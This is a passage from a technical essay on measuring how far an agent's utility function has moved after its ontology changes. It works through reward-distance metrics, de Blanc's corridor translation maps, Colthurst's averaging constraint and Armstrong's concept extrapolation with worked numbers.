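With ten states of equal weight, the average of R1 is still 1, but the average of R2 rises from 1 to 1.7, because R2 now takes its highest value in eight of the ten states. The correlation falls to 1/√(2 × 4.1), or about 0.35, and the Pearson distance rises to about 0.57.

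Kendall's distance, the share of reversed pairs, also changes. Before the split, one of the three pairs, B and C, is reversed. Afterwards there are 45 pairs, of which eight are reversed and 28 are ties between kinds of B. If ties count as agreement, the distance falls from 1/3 to 8/45, or about 0.18. If we drop the ties, it rises to 8/17, or about 0.47.

Splitting other states has different effects. The table gives both distances between R1 and R2 when the agent splits one or more states into eight identical kinds and weights every state equally. Kendall's distance excludes ties.

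| States split into eight | Pearson distance | Kendall's distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| A and B | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.33 |

R1 and R2 both rank A worst but differ on B and C. Splitting A adds states on which they agree, and splitting both B and C adds states on which they differ. If the largest acceptable Pearson distance were 0.4, a change from R1 to R2 would be too large with the original three states but acceptable if the agent had first learned to distinguish eight kinds of A.

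Finer splits make this worse. If A and B each split into 100 kinds, the Pearson distance is about 0.10, and if B and C do instead, it is about 0.98. Splitting the right states finely enough can bring the distance arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The worst-case regret stays at 75% in every case, because each option the agent has after a split has the same value as one it had before.

This is consistent with the theorems about STARC, because soundness requires a constant u for each environment, and splitting a state creates a new environment that may need a larger one. With three states, u must be at least 0.75/0.50 = 1.5 to cover this pair of functions. With 100 kinds each of A and B, it must be more than 7. Whether a distance of 0.10 is reassuring or alarming can therefore depend on the ontology.

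The fault is easy to overlook because it never appears when the two functions express the same preferences. If the agent keeps R1, the distance from R1 to itself is 0 however many kinds of B there are and whatever their weights, so testing a distance only on agents whose values had not changed would not reveal the fault.

### Sharing the old weight

One repair is to divide B's old weight equally among the eight kinds of B, so that each gets 1/24 while A and C keep 1/3 each. Every average in the calculation is then the same as before the split. R1 and R2 again have an average of 1, their correlation is 0.5 and the Pearson distance is 0.50. Kendall's distance returns to 1/3 if we weight each pair by the product of its members' weights and drop the ties. If the ties still counted as agreement, it would be about 0.29.

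Sharing the weight requires knowing which of the ten states came from B. A list that matches each new state to the old one it came from is a simple translation map. Extending R1 from B to the kinds of B already requires such a map.

Merging states that have the same value under R1 and the same value under R2 is not a reliable substitute for the map, because a negligible change in values can then change the distance substantially. Merging works in the example, where it turns the ten states back into three. But if R2 came to value the eight kinds of B very slightly differently, say between 2 and 2.001, they would no longer merge and the distance would jump from 0.50 to about 0.57.

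If states are weighted by how often an agent visits them, the eight kinds of B together keep B's old weight, as long as the agent's behaviour doesn't change. An agent that spent a third of its time in B still spends a third of its time in the eight kinds combined. Equal weights, which Gleave and colleagues used in a grid example and Skalse and colleagues used for EPIC and DARD in their random environments, give B a larger total share after the split. But an agent that learns new distinctions may well behave differently, and a distance with visit-based weights would then reflect its new habits as well as its new values. Mirage shows that these weights can also hide a large change in a state the agent rarely reaches.

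### A distance based on ranges

STARC also allows a distance that uses no weights. Skalse and colleagues show that one can normalise a reward by its range, the gap between the best and worst that any policy can achieve, and the range can also be used for the final measurement. For a single choice, R1 becomes (0, 0.5, 1) and R2 becomes (0, 1, 0.5). Subtracting R2 from R1 gives (0, −0.5, 0.5), whose range is 1 out of a possible 2. Splitting a state into identical copies adds no new values, so it doesn't change this distance.

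This distance also needs no new constant after a split, because u can always be 1. If R2 ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ causes no loss under the rescaled R2. Any loss under the rescaled R1 must then come from the difference between the two functions, and can't be more than the range of that difference. A distance of 0.3 therefore guarantees a loss of at most 30% of R1's range, regardless of the number of states.

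The drawback is that the range does not depend on how many states change in value. Suppose an agent has a thousand states, one worth 0, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0.5. The distance is 0.5 whether the agent raises one of the 0.5 states to 1 or raises 500 of them. Someone who thinks the second change is larger needs to weight the states, and has to say what happens to the weights when a state is split.

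### Invariance under splitting

The example suggests a requirement for any distance meant to work across ontologies: splitting a state without revaluing it should leave the distance unchanged. Let f send each new state to the old one it came from, and let U∘f be the function that gives each new state the value U gave its old one. If d₀ is the distance on the old states and d₁ the distance on the new ones, then for all U and V:

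d₁(U∘f, V∘f) = d₀(U, V)

The Pearson distance meets this requirement if the old state's weight is divided among the new states, but not if all states are weighted equally. The range distance uses no weights and meets the requirement.

The requirement fixes the total weight of the new states but not how it is divided among them. The division affects the distance only once the agent starts to value those states differently. Suppose B splits into two kinds, and the agent's new function gives 0 to A, 1 to the first kind of B, 4 to the second and 2 to C, while R1 gives 1 to both kinds. The Pearson distance between the two functions is about 0.45 if each kind gets half of B's old weight, and about 0.29 if the second kind is rare and gets only a tenth. Both divisions satisfy the requirement, but with a threshold of 0.4, the agent's new values would count as its own only if the second kind gets a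 tenth.

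## De Blanc's corridor with one more square

When a state splits, each new state comes from one old state, and a list can record which. But an agent that finds one more square in a corridor than it expected can't say which of its old squares the extra one came from. For cases like this, De Blanc proposed a method that calculates a translation map by comparing the agent's old and new models of the world. The map assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. De Blanc wanted to give an agent usable goals after a change of ontology and did not discuss distance. But the map also lets one compare old and new utilities, and his paper includes a worked example with enough detail to do so.

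### Two models with the same inputs and outputs

De Blanc considers finite state models. At each time step the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left" or "right", the world enters one of finitely many hidden states, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. The next state depends on the current state and the motor symbol, while the sensor symbol depends only on the state. Either dependence may be probabilistic.

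Two kinds of matrix describe such a model. For each motor symbol x, the transition matrix Tˣ has one column per state, listing the probability of each possible next state if the agent does x. The output matrix A has one column per state, listing the probability of receiving each sensor symbol there. A model with n states, m motor symbols and s sensor symbols needs m matrices of size n × n and one of size s × n. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

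The two models can have different numbers of states, but de Blanc requires them to share their motor and sensor symbols, which he treats as fixed by the agent's body. Old and new states can therefore be compared by what the agent would sense in them and where each action would lead, even if they have nothing else in common.

The map φ should depend only on this structure, not on the names of the states. If the two models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing so. De Blanc expects near-isomorphism to be the usual case, because both models describe the same reality.

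The map runs from new states to old ones because the old utility function U is defined on the old ones. If we write U as a row of numbers, the product Uφ gives each new state the probability-weighted average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it. A list that matches each new state to a single old one is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

### The criterion

De Blanc looks for φ and a map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not exactly undo φ. He chooses the pair using a version of bisimulation, a computer science term for a relation between two systems that can each simulate the other. The new model's prediction for an action should be close to the result of translating the current state into the old model with φ, applying the old transition matrix, and translating back with φ⁻¹. This means φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other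 direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also agree about sensor symbols, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which scores how badly a distribution Q approximates a true distribution P by adding up P ln(P/Q) over all outcomes. If the true outcome is certain, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that Q gave it. The score is then 0 if Q gave it probability 1, about 0.69 if Q gave it 1/2, and infinite if Q ruled it out. Writing D for the sum of these scores over all columns of a matrix, the best pair of maps minimises

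Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The paper's formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms. These products are generally undefined, because φ⁻¹ acts on distributions over old states and A₀ produces distributions over sensor symbols, so the version above follows de Blanc's verbal description instead.

### Four squares become five

In the example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). It then discovers that the corridor has five squares, perhaps by counting its steps from one end to the other.

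De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent should still go to the right end. He allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", it might stop one square short, since the corridor is longer than it expected. He finds any other answer counterintuitive.

He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and improves the score by small changes until none helps. The search found several local optima, pairs of maps that no small change improves but that may not be the best overall. The best result of ten runs gave this φ:

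| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The companion φ⁻¹ was:

| Old square | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.715 | 0.270 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

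Each row (printed as a column in the paper) is a probability distribution, apart from rounding. The ends of the new corridor match the ends of the old one, and the new middle square is about equally likely to be either of the old inner squares. The translated utility Uφ is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

The simulation is far from perfect. Suppose the agent is on the second new square and moves right, which takes it to the third. When the old model is used to predict this, φ sends the second new square to the second old one, and moving right leads to the third old one. φ⁻¹ then sends that to the third new square with a probability of only 0.283. This prediction adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the criterion. Over all squares and both actions, simulating five squares with four adds 5.30 and simulating four with five adds 1.56. The sensor terms add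 about 0.02, for a total of 6.88.

That total is a kind of distance between two models of a corridor. It depends only on transitions and sensor symbols, so it is the same whatever the agent wants.

In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) find the same imbalance between directions when they compare detailed and coarse causal models of one system. Two of their four measures follow the same routes as de Blanc's transition terms but use a different distance to compare the results. The paper proves that the error of simulating the detailed model through the coarse one is never smaller than the error of simulating the coarse model through the detailed one.

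They also show that the best map depends on the measure. In one simulation, a laboratory wants to predict car accidents from smoking but replaces part of its detailed model with a coarse one. The detailed model gives smokers an accident probability of 0.766. The prediction is 0.680 with the map that loses the least information through the coarse model, and 0.341 with the map that makes the two models' coarse results agree best. The second map does better, however, when the task is to match a coarse health index. A distance between preferences that relies on a translation map will likewise depend on what the map was optimised for.

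### Limits of the method

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It applies only to finite state models, and he leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the states are continuous. He also questions his decision to separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. One could instead use a single model in which only some states have utilities, and have the agent generalise to the rest. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

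In a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter wrote that looking for specific algorithms "seems doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution is treated as the true one. The corridor suggests a reason to treat the real transitions as the true distribution, as de Blanc did, but not a reason to choose this divergence. Its transitions are all certain, so if the roles were swapped, any prediction that gave some probability to a wrong square would score as infinitely bad. With de Blanc's order, the score is infinite only if the prediction gives no probability to what really happens. Zennaro and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance,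 which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

The search also stopped short of the minimum. The corridor is symmetric under swapping left and right, but the printed φ⁻¹ is slightly lopsided. Suppose we make it symmetric, so that the second old square goes to the second new one with probability 0.71 and to the middle with 0.29, the third old square does the mirror image, and φ splits the middle evenly. The criterion, as de Blanc describes it in words, then falls from 6.88 to about 6.79. The two pairs of maps are so similar that the distances below would hardly change. In a larger model, though, different local optima might translate the same goal in quite different ways, and ten runs might not find the best one.

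### There and back

A simple test of a translation is to convert a utility function into the new ontology and back, by multiplying U by φ and then by φ⁻¹. If the result differs from U, the translation has lost part of the goal, even though the agent's values never changed.

The goal of standing at the right end comes back unchanged as (0, 0, 0, 1). The goal of standing on the second square, U = (0, 1, 0, 0), becomes (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0) on the new squares. Translating back to the old squares gives the second square 0.715 × 1 + 0.270 × 0.503, or about 0.85, and the third 0.283 × 0.503, or about 0.14. The result is (0, 0.85, 0.14, 0), so an agent that was indifferent between the third square and the ends now slightly prefers the third.

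Repeating the trip makes this worse. After three trips the utilities are about (0, 0.66, 0.31, 0), and the gap between the second and third squares has shrunk from 1 to 0.35. An agent that switched back and forth between two ontologies and translated its goals each time would gradually stop distinguishing the two squares.

De Blanc prints the product φφ⁻¹, which gives the result of the round trip for every goal. One entry is wrong. In the printed matrix, the goal of standing at the left end returns with a value of 0.137 on the third square, but multiplying the two maps gives 0.001. The column should be a probability distribution, but as printed it adds up to 1.136. Replacing 0.137 with 0.001 brings the sum to 1.

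De Blanc observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. This overstates how close φ⁻¹φ is, the matrix that converts goals from the new squares to the old ones and back. The goal of standing on the middle new square returns as (0, 0.270, 0.276, 0.283, 0). The middle square no longer has the highest value, although the three inner values are so close that rounding or a slightly better search could change their order. The old corridor has no middle square, so the conversion can't preserve a goal that depends on one.

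*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) builds this asymmetry into its method. Mapping from the coarse model to the detailed one and back must restore everything, but mapping from the detailed model to the coarse one and back may lose information. De Blanc's φ would meet this requirement if its companion map instead sent the second old square to the second new one and the third old square to the fourth new one. Every old goal would then be unchanged after the round trip.

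The criterion gives that companion an infinite score because, when the agent moves right from the second new square, the prediction through the old model puts it on the fourth new square with certainty, but it lands on the third. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ avoids this by giving the middle square some probability, which blurs the second and third old squares together. A map that predicts well is therefore not always the one that best preserves preferences.

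### Comparing on the new squares or the old

Suppose an agent's old goal was the second square, U = (0, 1, 0, 0), and its new utility function is V = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Both actions move the agent off the second square, so it can't stay there, but it can still value being there. We can measure how far its values have moved by carrying U forward and comparing it with V on the five new squares, or by carrying V back and comparing it with U on the four old ones.

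On the new squares, U becomes (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). It differs from V only on the middle square, so the largest gap is 0.503. On the old squares, V becomes (0, 0.715, 0, 0), and the largest gap is 1 − 0.715 = 0.285. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent's new values count as foreign when compared on the new squares, but as its own when compared on the old ones.

The disagreement is even larger if we rescale every function to run from 0 to 1. The function (0, 0.715, 0, 0) is U multiplied by 0.715, so it expresses the same preferences, and the distance on the old squares falls to 0. The distance on the new squares is still 0.503.

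The table gives the rescaled distances for three agents that all started with the second square as their goal.

| New utilities V | Distance on new squares | Distance on old squares |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0, 0): second square only | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0): the translation Uφ | 0 | 0.17 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0, 0): second and middle squares equally | 0.50 | 0.29 |

With a threshold of 0.1, only the agent that adopted the translation passes the test on the new squares. On the old squares, only the agent that values the second square alone passes, and the agent that exactly followed de Blanc's method fails because of the round-trip loss.

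Comparing on the new squares takes every new square into account, but it measures the agent against φ's estimate that the middle square is worth about the average of its neighbours. The agent had no opinion about a middle square when it believed there were four squares, so part of the 0.503 may reflect a new opinion rather than a changed one. Many other functions on the five squares would also fit the old values, and there is no special reason the agent should have arrived at Uφ. Comparing on the old squares avoids relying on this estimate, but it averages over several new squares and so loses the differences between them.

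### Minimising over all maps

One could try to remove the dependence on direction by minimising over translations. Cai and Lim (2020), in *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions*, studied a similar problem for probability distributions, such as one on a line and one in three-dimensional space. One can project the higher-dimensional distribution into the smaller space, or find a distribution in the larger space that projects onto the lower-dimensional one. Both methods give the same smallest distance when one minimises over shifts and over all projections that preserve lengths within the smaller space. Cai and Lim prove this for a wide range of distances, including Kullback–Leibler divergence.

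Their distance is zero whenever the smaller distribution is a rotated or shifted copy of a projection of the larger one. This makes sense if only the shape of a distribution matters, but for preferences it would mean choosing the translation to suit V. An agent that once wanted the right end and now wants the left could translate the new left end as the old right end and report a distance of 0. De Blanc's criterion prevents this because it fixes the maps without using utilities.

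But the structure of the models doesn't always determine the translation. Suppose a sealed box contains either a diamond or a piece of glass. The agent can't look inside, and no action changes the contents or has an effect that depends on them. The old and new models each have two states, "diamond" and "glass", with identical transitions and sensor symbols. Matching diamond with diamond gives a perfect score on de Blanc's criterion, but so does matching diamond with glass, because the criterion doesn't use the states' names. If the agent valued the diamond before and still does, the first translation gives a distance of 0 and the second a distance of 1.

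D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity, since even a map that meets all their conditions may not be the true one. In the case they study, with linear maps and normally distributed variables with mean zero, reversing the sign of the best map gives another that scores just as well. An agent that wanted to maximize some quantity would minimize it if its goal were translated with the wrong sign. De Blanc's maps can't reverse a sign, because their entries are probabilities, but the diamond shows that they can still exchange a good state for a bad one.

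### Changes that disappear

Some changes in the new utilities have no effect at all when carried back. One of them is

N = (0, −0.378, 1, −0.396, 0)

which raises the value of the middle square and lowers that of its two neighbours. The second old square averages over the second and middle new squares, so its value changes by 0.715 × (−0.378) + 0.270 × 1, which is 0 to three decimal places. The third old square's value changes by 0.283 × 1 + 0.715 × (−0.396), which is also 0. The values of the end squares don't change either. Any multiple of N disappears in the same way.

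Suppose an agent used to want the right end and its new values should be (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Instead, they have also changed by four times N, which makes them

V = (0, −1.512, 4, −1.584, 1)

The agent now values the middle square four times as much as the right end. It can't stay on the middle square, but walking back and forth between the middle and second squares gives it an average of about 1.24 per step, more than the 1 it gets by staying at the right end. It would therefore leave the right end for good. Its utilities are still (0, 0, 0, 1), apart from rounding, when carried back to the old squares, so the distance there is 0. On the new squares, the rescaled distance is 1, the maximum.

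Better numbers in φ⁻¹ would change N, but they would not prevent this. A utility function on five squares has five independent values, and one on four squares has four. Carrying utilities back is a linear map, because each old value is a weighted sum of new ones. For any linear map, the number of dimensions it takes in equals the number it reaches plus the number it sends to zero. This map takes in five dimensions and can reach at most four, so it must send at least one to zero, whatever numbers φ⁻¹ contains.

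The finer the new ontology, the more the agent's values can change without affecting a comparison on the old states. If the agent discovered that the corridor had 100 squares, mapping its utilities back to the four old states would erase at least 96 independent changes.

Carrying U forward loses nothing here, because new squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 receive the four old values unchanged. When an ontology shrinks, carrying values forward can lose information. Suppose an agent believes in five squares and discovers that there are four. De Blanc's criterion has the same value if the two models are swapped, so φ and φ⁻¹ swap roles. An agent that wanted the right end and one that started with V would then receive the same translated goal, so a distance of 0 from that goal would be consistent with either set of starting values.

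At the extreme, the coarser model has a single state. Zennaro and colleagues give an example in which a sensible simplification of a lung cancer model has an error of about 0.385 on one of their measures. Merging the whole model into one state reduces the error to 0, even though the result contains no information. Translating preferences into such a model would make every agent indifferent, so no two agents' preferences could differ. A small translation error therefore doesn't guarantee that the distance will reflect much of the difference between preferences.

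### New values defined by the translation

De Blanc's agent takes Uφ as its new utility function V, rather than forming new values and checking them against the old ones. V − Uφ is therefore 0 on every new square, whatever U was and however poor φ is. Suppose a faulty search returned a map that reversed the corridor, matching the new left end with the old right end. An agent that had wanted the right end would now have the utilities (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so it would walk to the left end and stay there. Its distance from the translation would still be 0, and it would pass any threshold, because V was defined as the translation. The distance doesn't measure whether the agent still wants what it wanted before.

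The distance is informative only if the agent reached its new values some other way, for example by learning from experience in the longer corridor or by reflecting on why it had wanted to stand at the right end. Suppose it decides that it had really wanted to be three steps from the left end, which in the new corridor is one square short of the right end. De Blanc thought this alternative slightly stretched plausibility. With V = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and Uφ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), the largest gap is 1, so any threshold below the maximum would rule it out. An agent that had come to want the left end would be at the same distance.

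## Many new value functions that fit the old one

Even with a good map φ, the translated utility Uφ may not capture what an agent would want in its new ontology. Thomas Colthurst raised this objection to de Blanc's method in 2013. In his example, a robot believes its universe is a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to reach position 9, so U(x) = x. It then finds that there are a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. Each old position was a block of ten new ones, so the map is φ(y) = floor(y/10), which drops the last digit of y.

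The translated utility is 0 on positions 0 to 9, 1 on positions 10 to 19, and so on up to 9 on positions 90 to 99. A robot that follows it has no reason to go on from position 90 to position 99, because both have utility 9. Colthurst thinks the robot probably wants a utility that rises with every step, such as y/10, where y is the position.

He also doubts that finding φ is the hard part, because evidence for a new ontology usually includes a map. Special relativity put a limit on velocities, but it also included a rule for combining them. The remaining problem is choosing a utility function once the map is known.

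Colthurst's remedy first requires the new utilities within each block to average to the old utility of that position. Many functions meet this constraint, so he adds a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions, and picks the most probable function that meets the constraint. We call a new utility function an admissible translation if it meets every requirement that a method sets for translating the old one. The staircase is admissible under the averaging constraint alone. The function y/10 is not, because its average over block x is x + 0.45 rather than x, but subtracting 0.45 everywhere makes it admissible without changing any preference.

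The staircase and the slope are very close. With all positions weighted equally, their correlation is about 0.995, and their Pearson distance, the correlation-based measure used above for rewards, is about 0.05.

One reply to Colthurst is that de Blanc's φ can be probabilistic, so Uφ need not jump. For example, position 12 could count as old position 1 with probability 0.75 and old position 0 with probability 0.25. Its utility would then be 0.75, the same as its value on the corrected slope. But Uφ is an average of old utilities, so it cannot exceed the highest old utility, 9. If the last block must average 9, every position in it must be worth 9, and the robot still has no reason to go on from 90 to 99.

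### The constraint sets no limit on distance

A function can also fall within each block and jump up at the start of the next. One example is x − d/10 + 0.45, where x is the first digit of a position and d is the second. It meets the constraint but reverses the order of 450 of the 4,950 pairs of positions relative to the slope. The Pearson distance between the two functions is about 0.10.

The differences can be far larger. Let S be the staircase and h any function that averages zero in every block. Then S + A·h meets the constraint for every number A, because adding A·h doesn't change the block averages. With h = d/10 − 0.45, the slope is S + h and the falling function is S − h.

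Since S is constant within each block and h averages zero there, S and h are uncorrelated. If their variances are σ² and τ², the correlation between S + A·h and S − A·h is

ρ = (σ² − A²τ²) / (σ² + A²τ²)

As A grows, ρ approaches −1 and the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), approaches its maximum of 1. In the example, σ² is 8.25 and τ² is 0.0825, so the distance is A/√(100 + A²).

| A | Utility of position 9 under S + A·h | Utility of position 90 under S + A·h | Distance between S + A·h and S − A·h |
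|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 8.55 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 13.5 | −4.5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 45 | −36 | 0.995 |

When A is 10, the utility is the sum of the two digits minus 4.5, so the robot is indifferent between positions 9 and 90. When A is 100, the last digit matters most and the robot prefers position 9 to position 98. A robot whose utility is S − 100h would rank 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs of positions in the opposite order, even though both utilities average to exactly the old value in every block.

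The averaging constraint therefore sets no bound by itself. Let D be the largest distance between two admissible translations. If the threshold for acceptable distance is below D, some agent can adopt one admissible translation and still be too far from another. With a threshold of 0.07, a robot that adopts the slope passes if we compare it with the staircase and fails if we compare it with the falling function. We can't apply such a threshold until we have a way to select one translation.

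If the threshold is below half of D, no new value function can pass against every admissible translation. The two translations that are furthest apart are D apart, so by the triangle inequality no function can be within the threshold of both. Under the averaging constraint, D is effectively 1, which rules out every useful threshold.

Measuring from the nearest admissible translation doesn't help either. If a robot now wants the opposite end of the line, its utility −S is at distance 1 from the staircase but only about 0.74 from S + 100h.

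### Where the prior could come from

Colthurst suggests three sources for the prior:

- Smoothness: two states should have similar utilities if the robot's actions easily lead from one to the other.
- Symmetry: if rearranging the states leaves the effects of actions unchanged, it should leave utilities unchanged too.
- Simplicity: a short, fast computer program should be able to compute the utilities.

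He calls these considerations meta-preferences, but points out that having a name for them doesn't tell anyone how to construct them.

The slope is the smoothest of these four functions if we measure roughness by squaring the change in utility at each step along the line and adding up the results. The total is 0.99 for the slope, 9 for the staircase, about 33 for the falling function and 666 for the sum of the digits. The smoothest admissible function levels off slightly near both ends, which lowers the total, but it is only about 0.01 from the slope in Pearson distance.

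Symmetry can be a reason to choose the staircase instead. Suppose each old position is a railway carriage and the new positions are ten identical seats in each carriage. Shuffling the seats within a carriage changes nothing, and the staircase is the only admissible function that gives identical seats the same value. Colthurst's line has only one symmetry, reflection, and a function with that symmetry would value both ends equally, which the constraint rules out.

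Preferring simpler value functions only partly narrows the choice. A program that adds the two digits of the robot's position is very short, but a robot that used this sum as its value function would be indifferent between positions 9 and 90.

Colthurst gives another case, this time with a new item rather than a finer division. A robot is risk-averse about a resource X, so it prefers a certain gain to an even chance of twice as much. It then discovers another resource, Y. Unless the robot knows something about how Y can be exchanged for X, only meta-preferences can make it risk-averse about Y. Colthurst thinks there is no predetermined right answer, and that the robot's designer has to give it good meta-preferences as well as a good utility function.

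If the prior picks out a single function, D falls to zero and any threshold can be applied, but the distance then depends on the prior as much as on the old values. A robot that adopts the staircase is at a distance of 0 if the prior favours symmetry among seats, and 0.05 if it favours the slope. A prior that only rules out implausible functions leaves some gap, and the threshold must be at least that large. For a threshold of 0.4 to work even for the single family in the table, the prior would have to exclude every A above about 4.4, and the robot's old utilities give no reason to choose that cutoff.

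### Features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, works on a related problem, in which old values can be translated into new concepts in more than one way. He uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the features or concepts behind a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for extending them to the new situation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, traces the problem to how most human concepts refer to bundles of correlated features.

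Their example is the definition of death. When people defined death as the heart stopping, a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, so it didn't matter which feature the definition used. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and people whose hearts had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Doctors switched to a definition based on the brain, and might have to change it again if someone learned to repair brains.

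AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* gives an example small enough to measure. An AI gets rewards for images of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, but not for images of unsmiling people marked "sad". Later it learns to change the text. Two reward functions fit all the old images, one based on the expression and one on the text.

| Image | Reward by expression | Reward by text |
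|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "happy" | 1 | 1 |
| Smiling, "sad" | 1 | 0 |
| Unsmiling, "happy" | 0 | 1 |
| Unsmiling, "sad" | 0 | 0 |

Let m be the share of new images in which expression and text conflict. If the two kinds of conflicting image are equally common, and so are the two kinds of matching image, the correlation between the reward functions is 1 − 2m and their Pearson distance is √m. The distance is 0.10 when 1% of the images are conflicting and 0.71 when half are. It therefore depends on how often the AI sees conflicting images after the change, even though the old rewards and the two reward functions stay the same.

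We can build a family like S + A·h here too by adding A times the difference between the two rewards (expression minus text) to their average. The difference is zero on every old image, so any A fits the old rewards. Setting A to ½ and −½ gives the two functions in the table. If all four kinds of image are equally common, setting A to 5 and −5 gives functions about 0.995 apart. The function with A = 5 assigns 5.5 to a smiling face marked "sad" and −4.5 to an unsmiling face marked "happy".

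### One successor, several or none

Armstrong's sequence of forum posts, *Generalised models*, develops a formalism for such changes. An early version, *technical model refinement formalism*, defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of gases, where the old model relates pressure, volume and temperature by the ideal gas law, and the new one describes atoms bouncing around. One can translate the new model's probabilities into the old features and check whether they match the old model's. If they match exactly, the new model is a pure refinement. If there are several types of atom, they may not match, and a mismatch means the change has also exposed errors in the old model.

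Armstrong says a distance metric could measure how well two models correspond in typical environments. Like the total score in de Blanc's corridor, this would compare predictions and not what the agent wants. Armstrong made the formalism general enough to cover any change of ontology, but he wasn't sure it was useful except as a thinking tool. One can easily use it to build toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails.

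Armstrong doesn't expect every concept to have a single successor. A car painted a new colour is still a car, but temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of heat or cold. The ancient Greek elements have no real successor, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds. Values can also have more than one possible successor. Legal equality is, in Armstrong's view, a good extrapolation of human feelings about fairness, but he thinks people starting again from the same feelings might have arrived at something else.

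New data can narrow the choice. In one of Armstrong's examples, each image shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also distinguish the images. If the AI then sees many images with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If it sees left halves of digits joined to different right halves, other features matter. Unlabelled images can therefore show which features vary independently, but not which of them the rewards were about.

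Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pressed Armstrong on extrapolations that reverse a preference for no good reason. For example, someone may always have wanted a high bank balance. One extrapolation keeps this preference, while another reverses it once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a length it has never had before. Both fit everything the person has wanted so far. Armstrong replied that averaging would cancel such oddities, because for every extrapolation that reverses a value, another doubles it. Filan objected that the average of a value and its opposite is zero.

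The answer depends on which candidates go into the average. If the original preference has strength 1, averaging it with its reversal gives 0. Adding a third candidate with strength 2 raises the average to 2/3, so the person still wants a high balance. Armstrong eventually compared the problem to induction and appealed to a prior, based partly on complexity and partly on how rarely human values reverse like this. He would also count that most people, if asked, would say they didn't want their values to reverse. Like Colthurst, he uses preferences about preferences to exclude functions that the old values allow.

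### Keeping several candidates

One can also keep several extrapolations and put off choosing between them. Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms, so that a world which is terrible by any of them scores badly. He offers this as a placeholder and admits that it doesn't really work for directly opposed values. In the faces example, with all four kinds of image equally common, the two rewards are 0.71 apart, and their simple average is about 0.38 from each. By the triangle inequality, no reward function can be within 0.35 of both, so a threshold below 0.35 would still reject any new reward function on at least one of the two translations.

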